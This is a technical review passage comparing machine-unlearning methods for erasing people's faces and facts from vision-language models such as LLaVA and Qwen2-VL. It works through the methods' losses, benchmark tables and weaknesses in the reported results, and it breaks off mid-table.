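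Huo and colleagues wanted to meet their three requirements for a clean visual erasure without writing special training examples for each target. The model should fail image questions about the target, but keep its textual knowledge and its general visual ability. Their method, MMUnlearner, follows earlier work on choosing individual weights. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) describes two earlier examples, SalUn, which restricts gradient ascent to the weights with the most salient gradients, and WAGLE, which estimates how much each weight influences forgetting.

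MMUnlearner measures a weight's importance by its squared gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when the weight changes slightly, so a weight with a large squared gradient strongly affects the answers. For a data set *D* and a weight θ,

*S*(*D*) = (∂*L*<sub>D</sub> / ∂θ)²

Huo and colleagues use this to approximate the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights.

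They compute *S* for two data sets. The target set *T* contains image questions about the people to be forgotten. The preserved set *P* contains text questions about those same people, and image and text questions about everyone else. The mask for each weight is

*m* = 1 if *S*(*T*) / *S*(*P*) ≥ 1, otherwise 0

Training then minimises −*m* *L*<sub>f</sub> + *L*<sub>r</sub>. In practice, the mask multiplies the gradient of *L*<sub>f</sub>, so gradient ascent changes only the weights where *m* is 1. The retain term can still change every weight.

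Here is the calculation for two weights, with invented gradients:

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on target set | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gradient on preserved set | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| *S*(*T*) | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| *S*(*P*) | 0.0004 | 0.0081 |
| Ratio | 9 | 0.44 |
| Mask | 1 (updated) | 0 (protected) |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step of gradient ascent would change weight A by 0.006 and leave weight B unchanged, even though both matter equally for the target. If the model recognises Clara partly through weights like B, the mask leaves those weights unchanged by design.

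The ratio also doesn't measure a weight's absolute importance. A weight with gradients of 0.0002 and 0.0001 gets a ratio of 4 and passes, although it hardly affects either set. Because the threshold is 1, squaring the gradients doesn't change which weights pass, so the mask depends only on which gradient is larger in magnitude.

The comparison to the plain methods has a further problem. Huo and colleagues state that they used text questions only for evaluation, but their definition of *P* includes text questions about the targets. If the mask was computed using the same questions as the final test, MMUnlearner had information about what to protect that the other methods lacked.

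### Results on MLLMU-Bench

Huo and colleagues tested the methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, with the same learning rate and number of epochs for every method on a given model. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy in per cent:

| Model and method | Targets, image | Targets, text | Others, image | Others, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, before | 45.8 | 38.4 | 45.2 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 43.2 | 32.5 | 45.0 | 32.2 |
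| Gradient difference | 40.0 | 33.6 | 44.3 | 31.5 |
| KL minimisation | 42.4 | 33.6 | 44.9 | 32.0 |
| NPO | 43.2 | 33.6 | 45.2 | 32.2 |
| MMUnlearner | 31.2 | 34.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2-VL, before | 55.2 | 55.0 | 56.0 | 58.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 50.4 | 46.7 | 51.5 | 57.6 |
| Gradient difference | 54.4 | 52.8 | 38.8 | 54.4 |
| KL minimisation | 45.6 | 45.3 | 35.9 | 55.6 |
| NPO | 49.6 | 50.4 | 49.5 | 53.3 |
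| MMUnlearner | 44.0 | 54.4 | 56.0 | 55.7 |

In LLaVA, MMUnlearner lowered accuracy on the targets by 14.6 points for images and 4.2 for text. The plain methods all did the reverse, or close to it. The separation looks even clearer in Qwen2-VL, where accuracy on the targets fell by 11.2 points for images and 0.6 for text.

Gradient difference is the most useful comparison because it uses the same loss without the mask. In LLaVA, adding the mask lowered accuracy on images of the targets by a further 8.8 points, even though gradient ascent then changed fewer weights. Huo and colleagues attribute this to the mask removing much of the conflict between the forget and retain terms, which pull shared weights in opposite directions. The mask also kept accuracy 3.6 points higher on text questions about other people, but only 0.6 points higher on text questions about the targets, which are the real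 test of separation.

That last difference is too small to mean much. The scores for images of the targets are consistent with a forget set of 125 multiple-choice questions, five for each of 25 people. If there were about as many text questions, 0.6 points is less than one question, and MMUnlearner's lead over gradient ascent on the targets' text questions is about two questions. Its main advantage in LLaVA is therefore that it forgets faces better. There is little evidence that it protects the targets' biographies better than the plain methods do.

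Using the same training settings for every method may also favour MMUnlearner. Gradient ascent lowered image accuracy by only 2.6 points, and a longer run might have lowered it as much as MMUnlearner did. Comparing the damage at equal levels of forgetting would be fairer.

For Qwen2-VL, Huo and colleagues report that MMUnlearner scored 56.0% on images of other people, but *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* reports 47.4%, although most of its other results for the method match theirs. If the lower figure is right, the method lost 8.6 points on people it should have preserved, and the erasure was much less selective than the higher figure suggests.

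Sample answers about Anika Graves, an invented architect in the forget set, illustrate the intended result. After MMUnlearner, LLaVA described the person in her portrait as a marine biologist but still gave her birth year correctly when asked about her by name. After the plain methods, it called her an architect from the portrait and got her birth year wrong. The two questions are about different facts, so the example doesn't show that the model could still give her profession when asked about her by name.

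### CLEAR and UMU-Bench

Huo and colleagues report these changes on CLEAR, the benchmark of invented authors, after applying MMUnlearner. Image scores are accuracies, and text scores are ROUGE-L, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Targets, image | 63.3% → 36.2% | 67.0% → 50.0% |
| Targets, text | 0.367 → 0.348 | 0.116 → 0.123 |
| Others, image | 54.0% → 46.6% | 70.9% → 70.9% |
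| Others, text | 0.352 → 0.338 | 0.098 → 0.100 |

LLaVA lost 27.1 points on images of the targets, but its text score barely fell, whereas gradient ascent cut the text score from 0.367 to 0.153. This is better evidence of separation between visual and textual knowledge than the MLLMU-Bench result, although LLaVA also lost 7.4 points on images of other authors. Qwen2-VL's initial text scores were too low to tell whether its textual knowledge survived.

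Huo and colleagues rely less on CLEAR. Its generated portraits of the same author don't always look like the same person, and small changes in the training settings reduced models' accuracy to 0%.

MMUnlearner did much worse when the team behind *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting* ran it on UMU-Bench, which asks for each fact both with a picture and in text. These are the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

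| | Before | Gradient ascent | MMUnlearner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets, image | 76.0% | 53.7% | 46.0% |
| Targets, text | 82.0% | 58.0% | 52.2% |
| Others, image | 76.3% | 59.1% | 54.4% |
| Others, text | 69.5% | 66.4% | 59.2% |

Image and text accuracy on the targets both fell by about 30 points, so the separation disappeared. MMUnlearner also reduced text accuracy on other people more than gradient ascent did, although the mask should protect that knowledge. With Qwen2-VL, accuracy on the targets similarly fell by 20.2 points on images and 23.4 on text.

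The team was testing a competing method and may not have tuned MMUnlearner well. But LLaVA had learned the facts much better here than on MLLMU-Bench, where its text accuracy on the targets started at 38.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy had little room to fall there, so the small text losses may have made MMUnlearner look more selective than it is.

### Updating one part of the model at a time

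Huo and colleagues also restricted MMUnlearner to different parts of LLaVA, which gives some evidence about where visual knowledge lies. The accuracies are in per cent:

| | Nothing updated | Backbone and projector updated | Vision encoder updated | All three updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets, image | 45.8 | 30.4 | 33.6 | 31.2 |
| Targets, text | 38.4 | 33.4 | 33.0 | 34.2 |
| Others, image | 45.2 | 43.2 | 42.4 | 44.2 |
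| Others, text | 37.5 | 36.9 | 37.5 | 35.1 |
| Celebrities, image | 47.4 | 46.5 | 38.3 | 46.7 |
| Celebrities, text | 54.9 | 53.9 | 51.1 | 54.9 |

Changing the backbone and projector lowered image accuracy on the targets about as much as changing the encoder. The three scores correspond to 38, 42 and 39 correct answers out of 125, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

These results are evidence against the claim that visual knowledge has one location, at least if that means a developer must change that location to stop the model from answering. They don't show that the model stores the knowledge in both places, because a change anywhere between the picture and the answer can block recognition. For example, the version that updated only the backbone and projector had the lowest image accuracy, even though its encoder kept everything it had learned about the targets' faces.

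Updating both the encoder and the backbone erased no more than updating either alone. A larger effect might be expected if each held part of the knowledge, but accuracy was already approaching the level of guessing, which left little room for one.

The encoder-only version did the most harm on celebrities, lowering image accuracy by 9.1 points, compared with 0.9 for the backbone and projector. Huo and colleagues attribute this to computing the mask with a preserved set that contained no real people. The result also suggests that the encoder uses many of the same weights to recognise different people, so changes meant for one group of faces affect others.

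The encoder-only version's text scores raise a more serious question. Changing only the encoder can't affect answers to questions asked without an image, yet accuracy fell by 5.4 points on text questions about the targets and 3.8 on those about celebrities. Perhaps the text questions came with a placeholder image, the retain term changed the backbone though the forget term didn't, or the table contains an error. If the backbone did change, this version doesn't isolate the encoder, and half of the localisation evidence no longer holds.

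The ablation results also reflect how LLaVA learned about these people. Huo and colleagues made all three parts trainable when they taught the model the invented profiles, so that the encoder could learn the faces too. If they had frozen the encoder, it couldn't have stored anything specific to the targets. The results are therefore a poor guide to where a model stores the faces of real celebrities that it learned in its original training.

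### Where the changed weights lie

Huo and colleagues mapped the weights that each method changed most in LLaVA. Gradient ascent and NPO mainly changed MLP and attention blocks in the middle layers, and attention blocks in the early layers. MMUnlearner's changes were more concentrated and peaked in the middle MLP and attention blocks.

They see this as agreeing with earlier work, including that of Basu and colleagues, in which early attention transfers visual information and middle MLP blocks store facts. The match with Basu and colleagues is loose, because in their traces of LLaVA the important MLP blocks were in layers 1 to 4, and attention was what mattered in the middle layers. MMUnlearner's map is closer to the traces of text-only models. If the middle MLP blocks do store facts, they are also an odd place to find the weights for recognising faces, since they should hold the textual knowledge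 that the mask is supposed to protect.

The mask selected a larger share of the weights in Qwen2-VL than in LLaVA. Huo and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen2-VL's visual features are more robust and need larger changes. But the mask depends only on the two gradients and is fixed before training starts, so it can't be adjusted to how hard the features are to remove.

### Separate storage or separate gradients

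A weight can have different gradients for pictures and names even if the model stores each fact only once. For a weight in an MLP block, the gradient at one token is the activation of the weight's input neuron multiplied by an error signal from the later layers. Suppose a single neuron retrieves Clara's profession whether the question uses her portrait or her name. The portrait activates it at 0.9 and the name at 0.3, and the error signal is 0.1 in both cases. The gradients of its outgoing weight are then 0.09 and 0.03, and the ratio of their squares is 9. A mask based only on these two questions would label the weight as visual, although changing it would alter both answers.

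MMUnlearner's mask is even less able to detect such sharing, because it pools all the preserved questions. With 25 targets and 475 other people, text questions about the targets make up only about 2.6% of the preserved set. Suppose a weight matters equally for Clara's portrait and her name, but doesn't matter for anyone outside the targets. If every question counts equally, the other people's questions dilute the weight's preserved gradient to about a fortieth of its target gradient, so it easily passes the threshold. The mask would therefore select for erasure a store of facts about Clara that both routes share.

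This fits a finding by Huo and colleagues. To their surprise, MMUnlearner's accuracy on text questions improved as they raised the share of people to be forgotten from 5% to 15%. They attribute this to the growing influence of the preserved set. At 15%, text questions about the targets make up about 8% of that set, so the mask should protect them better. Weighting the four cells equally would be a simple way to test this.

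Other methods of choosing weights can also miss where a fact is stored. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the stage at which a text model looks up a fact from the later stage at which it extracts the answer. It argues that edits should target the look-up stage, because changing only the extraction stage can leave the fact in the model, and another kind of prompt might still retrieve it.

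A direct test requires a model whose storage sites are known in advance. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built such models by training text-only OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details about invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let training on each group change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied unlearning methods with three groups as the forget set and checked whether the weights that changed were the ones that held those groups' details.

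Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen storage weight shows more sign of erasure than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 means no localisation. For email addresses in the 1B model, the highest-scoring ordinary method was SimNPO, a relative of NPO, at 0.515. MemFlex, which uses gradients to find modules where the forget and retain sets diverge, scored no higher. Boglioni and colleagues restricted a version of gradient difference to the correct weights. It scored 0.915 but suppressed the forgotten answers only slightly better than SimNPO did. Suppressing the answers is therefore very weak evidence that a method changed the weights that stored them.

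Scattering each group's details over random individual weights is artificial, and may make them harder to find than knowledge stored in the usual way. The tests also did not include MMUnlearner, though the same design would suit it well because its mask also works on individual weights. Researchers could train a vision-language model's knowledge of faces into one set of weights and the biographies into another, then check which set the mask selects.

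## Erasure experiments that change only the vision module

MMUnlearner can change weights anywhere in the model, using gradients to choose which ones. A simpler way to protect textual knowledge is to freeze the language backbone and train only the vision encoder and the projector, as Wang and colleagues do in their 2025 method, Visual Knowledge Distillation. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* develops this approach further.

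### Blocking recognition

The two-step account of image questions motivates these experiments. If the vision module recognises Clara Schaefer and the backbone recalls her profession, damaging recognition should prevent the model from answering any question that depends on knowing whose portrait it is. Wang and colleagues also report that freezing the backbone cuts training time by more than half.

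Wang and colleagues cite Cohen and colleagues for this division of labour, but in Cohen and colleagues' experiments the backbone of LLaVA-1.5-7B had to process the visual tokens for about 13 layers before it could name many of the entities. The backbone therefore does part of the identification. The erasure can still work, because the backbone can identify Clara only from the visual tokens it receives.

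### Why the final answer is a poor guide

Most unlearning methods calculate their loss from the model's answer. With a frozen backbone, that loss can reach the vision module only by passing back through the backbone. If *v* stands for the visual tokens and θ for the vision module's weights, the chain rule gives

∂*L*/∂θ = (∂*L*/∂*v*) (∂*v*/∂θ)

The first factor shows which changes to the visual tokens would make "software engineer" less likely. Many different changes could do this, such as making Clara's face resemble someone else's or turning every portrait into noise. If both lower the probability of the right answer from 60% to 10%, they have the same forget loss. The retain loss should penalize the second change, but it also depends only on answers, so it doesn't directly specify which visual tokens the vision module should produce for other people's portraits.

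Wang and colleagues emphasise a different problem, arguing that the training signal becomes much weaker on its way back through the backbone. Their own results don't fit this well. Training with a loss on the answers reduced LLaVA's image accuracy on the targets to 40.0% when the whole model was trained, but to 15.8% when only the vision module was trained. The signal was evidently strong enough to change the vision module drastically, but the change wasn't selective, since accuracy on images of other people fell almost as far. Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that a loss on the answers is enough for forgetting and that the difficulty is retaining other visual knowledge.

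### Visual Knowledge Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is the model before erasure, and the student is the model being trained to forget. For each picture of someone to be remembered, the student's visual tokens should stay close to the teacher's. This target applies directly to the vision module's output, so training toward it doesn't require the backbone.

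The full loss is

*L* = −*m* α *L*<sub>f,image</sub> + *L*<sub>f,text</sub> + *L*<sub>r,image</sub> + *L*<sub>r,text</sub> + β ‖*v* − *v*<sub>0</sub>‖²

The subscripts f and r stand for the forget and retain sets, and the labels "image" and "text" mark the two kinds of question. The first term makes correct answers about the targets' portraits less likely, and the next three preserve the other answers. In the last term, *v* and *v*<sub>0</sub> are the student's and the teacher's visual tokens for a retained image. The weights α and β set the strength of forgetting and of distillation, and Wang and colleagues chose 1.25 and 0.3. The mask *m* works like MMUnlearner's.

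Training starts after the neuron pruning described earlier. Both the pruning and the mask apply to the encoder's MLP layers, especially the deeper ones, because previous research had linked deep layers to whole objects and early layers to textures.

If text questions come without an image, *L*<sub>f,text</sub> and *L*<sub>r,text</sub> should have no effect, because their gradients for the vision module are zero.

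Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on LLaVA-1.5-7B with MLLMU-Bench. The table gives accuracy on image questions, in per cent:

| Part trained | Added to the answer loss | Targets | Other invented people | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before erasure) | | 45.8 | 45.2 | 47.4 |
| Whole model | Nothing | 40.0 | 44.3 | 46.6 |
| Vision module | Nothing | 15.8 | 20.5 | 19.8 |
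| Vision module | Mask | 33.2 | 39.1 | 40.5 |
| Vision module | Distillation | 30.8 | 40.7 | 44.8 |
| Vision module | Mask and distillation | 29.8 | 45.0 | 46.9 |
| Whole model | Mask and distillation | 35.6 | 42.1 | 45.9 |

Training the vision module without the mask or distillation left all three scores below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had probably stopped choosing valid options. Adding either one repaired much of the damage, and adding both brought accuracy on other people back to within 0.2 points of its original value.

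Wang and colleagues also claim that distillation improves forgetting. With the mask, adding distillation lowered accuracy on the targets by 3.4 points, or about four questions. Without the mask, it raised that accuracy by 15 points, mostly because it kept the model from collapsing. The evidence for this claim is therefore a small difference in one comparison and a similar trend when they varied β.

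The method was also selective in Qwen2-VL-7B, where accuracy on images of the targets fell from 55.2% to 42.8% while accuracy on images of other people stayed at 56.0%. On CLEAR, LLaVA lost 29.1 points on the target authors and 4.4 on the others.

### Pushing a face away from itself

Distillation tells the vision module what to do with other people's portraits, but Clara's is still subject only to a loss on the answer. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting* adds a target for her portrait too. It averages her visual tokens into one vector, *z*, and compares this with *z*<sub>0</sub>, the vector that the original model produced for the same portrait. The push loss is

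*L*<sub>push</sub> = −log [ Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>s(z,k)</sup> / (e<sup>s(z,z₀)</sup> + Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>s(z,k)</sup>) ]

Each *k* is a vector that the original model produced at an earlier training step, and *s* is the cosine similarity divided by a constant called the temperature. The loss falls as *z* moves away from *z*<sub>0</sub>, whereas ordinary contrastive learning brings matching pairs together.

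With a temperature of 0.5 and a single stored vector whose cosine similarity to *z* stays at 0.5, the loss starts at −log(2.72 / 10.11) = 1.31, when *z* equals *z*<sub>0</sub>. It falls to −log(2.72 / 3.72) = 0.31 when *z* is at right angles to *z*<sub>0</sub>. Pushing *z* further away reduces the loss less and less, whereas a loss that only rewarded squared distance could fall without limit.

Moving Clara's vector away from its old position leaves open where it should go. A second loss pulls it towards an anchor, the average of the original model's vectors for the retained images in the current batch:

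*L*<sub>pull</sub> = 1 − cos(*z*, anchor)

Clara's portrait should then give the backbone roughly the same input as a typical portrait of someone else. The batch size on UMU-Bench was four, so the anchor is an average of very few pictures and changes at every step. Two more terms protect other knowledge. One keeps the visual tokens of retained images close to the original model's, as in distillation, and the other trains the model to keep answering questions about those images.

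The terms had these effects on LLaVA's image accuracy on MLLMU-Bench, in per cent:

| Terms, added one at a time | Targets | Other invented people | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 26.4 | 31.5 | 40.6 |
| Pull | 28.3 | 38.8 | 41.4 |
| Visual tokens of retained images | 29.6 | 40.7 | 42.8 |
| Answers about retained images | 32.2 | 43.2 | 45.6 |
| Null-space constraint | 29.6 | 45.0 | 47.0 |

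The pull was the most useful addition. It restored 7.3 points of retention on other people but reduced forgetting by 1.9 points. Each of the next two terms also improved retention but slightly weakened forgetting. Only the null-space constraint improved both.

The paper also reports that the push works much better than a squared-distance loss, which left accuracy on the targets at 40.0%. But all six scores in the squared-distance row are identical to those for gradient difference on the whole model, including text scores that had changed. The row looks like a copying error, so the advantage over squared distance remains unproven.

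### Confining the change to little-used directions

The null-space constraint limits how training can change each layer of the vision module. The method runs the retained images through the original model and records the vectors that enter the layer. It then finds the directions in which those vectors have almost no length, and lets the new weights respond only to those directions.

Suppose a layer receives vectors with just two numbers, and two tokens from retained portraits give (2, 0.1) and (−2, 0.1). Averaging the products of their entries gives the matrix

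*C* = [[4, 0], [0, 0.01]]

Its eigenvectors are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 4, and (0, 1), with eigenvalue 0.01. Other people's portraits use the first direction heavily and the second hardly at all, so the method picks the second.

The change to the layer's weights is the product of two small matrices, Δ*W* = *BA*. The method sets *A* to the chosen direction, here the row (0, 1), and freezes it. Training can change only *B*. Let a token from Clara's portrait be (2, 1), and suppose training arrives at *B* = (−3, 2), written as a column:

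| Input | *A* × input | Change in the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Clara: (2, 1) | 1 | (−3, 2) |
| Retained: (2, 0.1) | 0.1 | (−0.3, 0.2) |
| Retained: (−2, 0.1) | 0.1 | (−0.3, 0.2) |

Clara's output changes ten times as much as the others. If *A* had been (1, 0), all three outputs would have changed by the same amount, but the last one in the opposite direction.

The method would fail in this example if Clara's token were (3, 0), because multiplying it by *A* would give zero and no choice of *B* could change how the layer processes it. The constraint allows forgetting only if the target's portrait has components in directions that other portraits mostly lack. This is more likely in real layers, which have far more than two dimensions, but faces that closely resemble retained ones should be harder to erase.

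### Results on UMU-Bench

UMU-Bench gives the clearest picture of the complete method, because both models had learned the facts well beforehand:

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Targets, image | 76.0% → 44.2% | 62.0% → 40.4% |
| Targets, text | 82.0% → 82.0% | 70.1% → 70.1% |
| Others, image | 76.3% → 74.4% | 71.8% → 63.3% |
| Others, text | 69.5% → 69.5% | 60.5% → 60.5% |
| Celebrities, image | 44.8% → 43.2% | 48.0% → 36.1% |
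| Celebrities, text | 49.0% → 49.0% | 45.1% → 45.1% |

In LLaVA, image accuracy fell by 31.8 points on the targets and by less than 2 points on everyone else. The model still answers 44.2% of image questions about the targets correctly, so the erasure is incomplete, but it is the most selective on this benchmark.

The side effects were much larger in Qwen2-VL. Accuracy fell by 21.6 points on images of the targets, 8.5 on other invented people and 11.9 on celebrities. The method calculates its safe directions from retained images that show only invented people, which may help explain the drop on celebrities but not the drop on other invented people. The methods that trained the whole model did even worse, leaving accuracy on images of other invented people between 52.3% and 57.0%.

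### Whether the rest of the portrait stays readable

After a clean visual erasure, the model should still be able to give the colour of Clara's jacket. Neither vision-module method has reported scores on such questions. The pull loss could harm these answers because it moves the average of all Clara's visual tokens towards other people's portraits, which may change how the model represents her clothes and background as well as her face.

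*Where Identity Lives* measures how likely this kind of interference is. For each target, it asks LLaVA-1.5-7B two sets of questions about the same portrait, one that depends on knowing who the person is and one about visible features such as hair colour. It records each weight's squared gradient for both sets, then takes the cosine similarity between the two lists. With just two weights, the lists (4, 1) and (4, 1) have a similarity of 1 because the same weight matters most for both kinds of question, while (4, 1) and (1, 4) have a similarity of only 0.47. The overlap was highest in the vision encoder and projector, lower in the backbone's attention blocks and lowest in its MLP blocks, so by this measure the vision module is the worst part of the model in which to erase an identity.

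The same five researchers nevertheless built a method that changes only the vision encoder (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026). *AIM* first learns a single pattern of pixel changes that makes the unaltered model answer "I don't know" when added to the targets' portraits. It then trains the encoder to produce the same vectors from the ordinary portraits as it originally produced from the altered ones. To preserve the model's knowledge of other people, it makes each training step smaller in directions that strongly affect retained images, a gradual version of the null-space constraint. It calculates those directions in advance, so it doesn't need the retained images when a deletion request arrives.

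After this erasure, 82.7% of LLaVA's answers about visible features of the targets' portraits had the same meaning as before, compared with 66.2% after NPO and 33.3% after MMUnlearner. An encoder can evidently lose some of its ability to identify a person while still conveying what the person looks like. But the comparison is uneven because Lee and colleagues' method also erased less, lowering multiple-choice accuracy on the targets from 39.2% to 35.2%, while MMUnlearner lowered it to 29.6%.

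Forgetting was stronger in Qwen3-VL-8B, where accuracy fell from 68.0% to 53.6% on the targets and from 69.0% to 66.4% on other people. It was also stronger on ReMem, a benchmark designed to make sure the model has memorised the invented people before erasure. LLaVA's score there fell from 93.3% to 30.0% on the targets, but also from 100% to 76.7% on other people.

### What the frozen backbone guarantees

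*Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting* presents its unchanged text scores as a clear advantage over other methods. They are an advantage for developers, because freezing the backbone guarantees that the model answers text-only questions exactly as before. A developer could, for example, remove a politician's face and keep the biography.

The guarantee is not evidence that the model stores visual and textual knowledge separately, because the text scores would be the same under all three hypotheses about storage. Even replacing the vision encoder's weights with random numbers would leave LLaVA's text accuracy on the targets at 82.0%. Lee and colleagues more accurately write that text answers survive "by design" and list the remaining textual knowledge as a limitation of their method.

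LLaVA's image accuracy fell far more on the targets' portraits than on other people's, so training can change how the vision module represents some faces without changing the rest very much. These scores don't show that knowledge of faces can be separated from knowledge of facts.

The unchanged "real-world" scores on CLEAR are harder to accept. The 2026 results list them as text accuracy, at 85.4% for LLaVA and 91.4% for Qwen2-VL both before and after the erasure. Huo and colleagues report the same two starting scores, and the same LLaVA scores for all four plain methods, but for questions about pictures of real faces. If the questions do include images, freezing the backbone would not explain why the scores stayed exactly the same in both models. The scores listed after erasure may be copies of the original ones, entered on the assumption that text answers could not change.

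The label also affects how to interpret MANU's 17.1-point loss in that column. If the questions were about real faces, the loss fits the theory of a shared visual subspace better than it did when it looked like damage to textual knowledge.

### Text scores that should not have moved

In Wang and colleagues' 2025 experiments, text accuracy did change, as it had when Huo and colleagues restricted MMUnlearner to the vision encoder. The table gives text accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MLLMU-Bench, in per cent:

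| Experiment | Targets | Other invented people | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 38.4 | 37.5 | 54.9 |
| Huo and colleagues, MMUnlearner on the encoder | 33.0 | 37.5 | 51.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, answer loss only | 24.0 | 35.0 | 45.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, with mask | 33.4 | 36.1 | 52.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, with distillation | 30.6 | 34.9 | 53.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, full method | 35.8 | 36.1 | 54.9 |

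All of these scores should match the one in the first row. The drop from 38.4% to 35.8% is only about three questions, but the drop from 38.4% to 24.0% is about 18, too many to dismiss as noise. Huo and colleagues don't explain the change in the paper or its appendix. Wang and colleagues treat the differences as real effects of their method and credit the mask with preserving textual knowledge, even though they say they freeze the backbone and omit the image from text questions.

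A placeholder image with each text question is again a possible explanation, and it would allow the text terms in Wang and colleagues' loss to affect training. But if every question had the same blank picture, it is hard to see why accuracy fell by 14.4 points on the targets and only 2.5 on other invented people. A backbone that wasn't completely frozen would explain that difference more easily.

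The 2026 paper repeats the experiment of training only the vision module with gradient difference. Image accuracy on the targets is nearly the same as in 2025 (16.4%, compared with 15.8%), but this time text accuracy stays at 38.4%, its value before erasure. The paper also lists results for MMUnlearner restricted to the vision module. The three image scores are the same as those Huo and colleagues reported for the encoder alone, but all the text scores are at their original values. Given the architecture, the text scores should not change, and the paper does not explain why they did in the earlier results.

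### What the untouched backbone can still do

A vision-only erasure leaves the backbone's weights unchanged, so reconnecting the original vision module would restore all the original answers, including Clara's name and profession from her portrait. The backbone can still turn her original visual tokens into an identity, but with the edited vision module, her portrait no longer produces those tokens.

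The first stage of Lee and colleagues' method can make a model refuse questions about identity without removing any stored knowledge, because it trains only the pixel pattern and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In a pilot experiment, they trained the pattern on four identity questions and tested it on 11 others. LLaVA refused all of the new questions and Qwen3-VL refused 85%. For questions about visible features, the refusal rates were only 10% and 0%, respectively.

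Training only the projector's weights gives similar evidence. In *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting*, this lowered LLaVA's accuracy on images of the targets from 45.8% to 34.8%, about two-thirds of the full method's drop. As in Huo and colleagues' tests of separate modules, successfully erasing knowledge by changing one component is weak evidence that the component stored it.

*Where Identity Lives* tests this more directly by transplanting weights between LLaVA models. The researchers copied backbone weights from a model trained on the invented people into one that had never seen them, leaving the recipient's original vision module in place. The recipient then assigned higher probabilities to the right answers about the people in the portraits. Copying the MLP weights alone gave about 80% of the gain from copying MLP and attention weights together, and copying the attention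 weights alone gave 58%. The backbone can thus learn to link new faces to facts using a vision module that has learned nothing about those faces.

This does not show how much a vision module contributes when it learns the faces. The paper doesn't test the reverse transplant, putting a trained vision module into an untrained model. Its erasure methods add trainable weights only to the backbone, and if the initial training on the profiles did the same, the vision module could not have stored anything about them. Huo and colleagues trained the encoder on the profiles, so their models would suit the reverse test better.

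Erasure can also work with the vision module frozen. *Where Identity Lives* trained a quarter of the backbone's MLP layers, chosen by causal tracing. In LLaVA, the share of image answers that revealed a correct fact fell from 72% to 46% for the targets and from 71.1% to 63.5% for other people. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it fell from 84% to 36% for the targets and from 83.4% to 74.9% for other people.

Changing the backbone is more informative, because text answers can then change. *Where Identity Lives* reports one such test in LLaVA. In its causal traces, the MLP effects peaked in layers 0 to 5 for names and layers 7 to 12 for faces. The researchers therefore trained layers 0 to 5 to erase text answers about the targets, then trained layers 7 to 12 to erase image answers. Correct image answers about the targets fell from 72% to 38%. Correct text answers about other people fell only from 36% to 34%,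 whereas they fell to 18% when both steps trained the whole backbone.

This is evidence of some separation inside the backbone, since nothing in the design protected the text answers. However, it comes from a single run on part of MLLMU-Bench, and correct image answers about other people also fell, from 69% to 59%. The experiment also could not test the most important question, whether erasing a person's face from the backbone leaves their biography intact, because the first step had already erased text answers about the targets.

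*Stochastic Meta-Unlearning* (2026) instead erases knowledge from the language backbone, reconnects the frozen vision encoder and projector, and tests the combined model with images. This can show whether erasing a fact from text also removes it from answers about images. To test the reverse, researchers would have to erase only the backbone's answers about images of Clara and then ask about her by name.

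## How erasure is measured, and whether it spreads or reverses

Most of the erasure results so far are accuracies on multiple-choice questions, and a model can get some of those right by guessing. A four-point drop can be trivial or large, depending on how far above chance the model scored before erasure.

### Correcting for guessing

The example questions in MLLMU-Bench have four options. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and picks at random for the rest, its expected accuracy is

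*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

In Huo and colleagues' experiments, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.8% of image questions about the target people correctly before erasure, which makes *k* about 28%. It answered 38.4% of text questions correctly, which makes *k* about 18%, so more than half of its correct text answers were probably lucky guesses.

To find the share of this knowledge that a method removed, divide the fall in accuracy by the original distance from 25%. For MMUnlearner, which limits gradient ascent to selected weights, the result is (45.8 − 31.2) / (45.8 − 25), or 70%, for images and (38.4 − 34.2) / (38.4 − 25), or 31%, for text. The table applies the same correction to all of Huo and colleagues' results for the targets:

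| Method | LLaVA, image | LLaVA, text | Qwen2-VL-7B, image | Qwen2-VL-7B, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 13% | 44% | 16% | 28% |
| Gradient difference | 28% | 36% | 3% | 7% |
| KL minimisation | 16% | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| NPO | 13% | 36% | 19% | 15% |
| MMUnlearner | 70% | 31% | 37% | 2% |

After the correction, MMUnlearner removed about twice as large a share of face knowledge in LLaVA as in the other model, although the raw accuracy losses in the two models were similar, at 14.6 and 11.2 points. Its 4.2-point loss on LLaVA's text questions looks less like a minor side effect after the correction, since it is nearly a third of the textual knowledge that the test could detect. These shares are rough. If there were 125 text questions, each one would account for 6% of LLaVA's above-chance text accuracy.

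Random guessing may also be the wrong floor. A portrait shows roughly how old someone is, for example, so a model that had never learned Clara Schaefer's profile could still rule out some birth years. A model trained on everything except the forget set gives a better floor. Dontsov and colleagues used one for CLEAR, their benchmark of invented authors, and compared it with 11 erasure methods. These are some of their summary scores:

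| | Forget set | Retain set | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|
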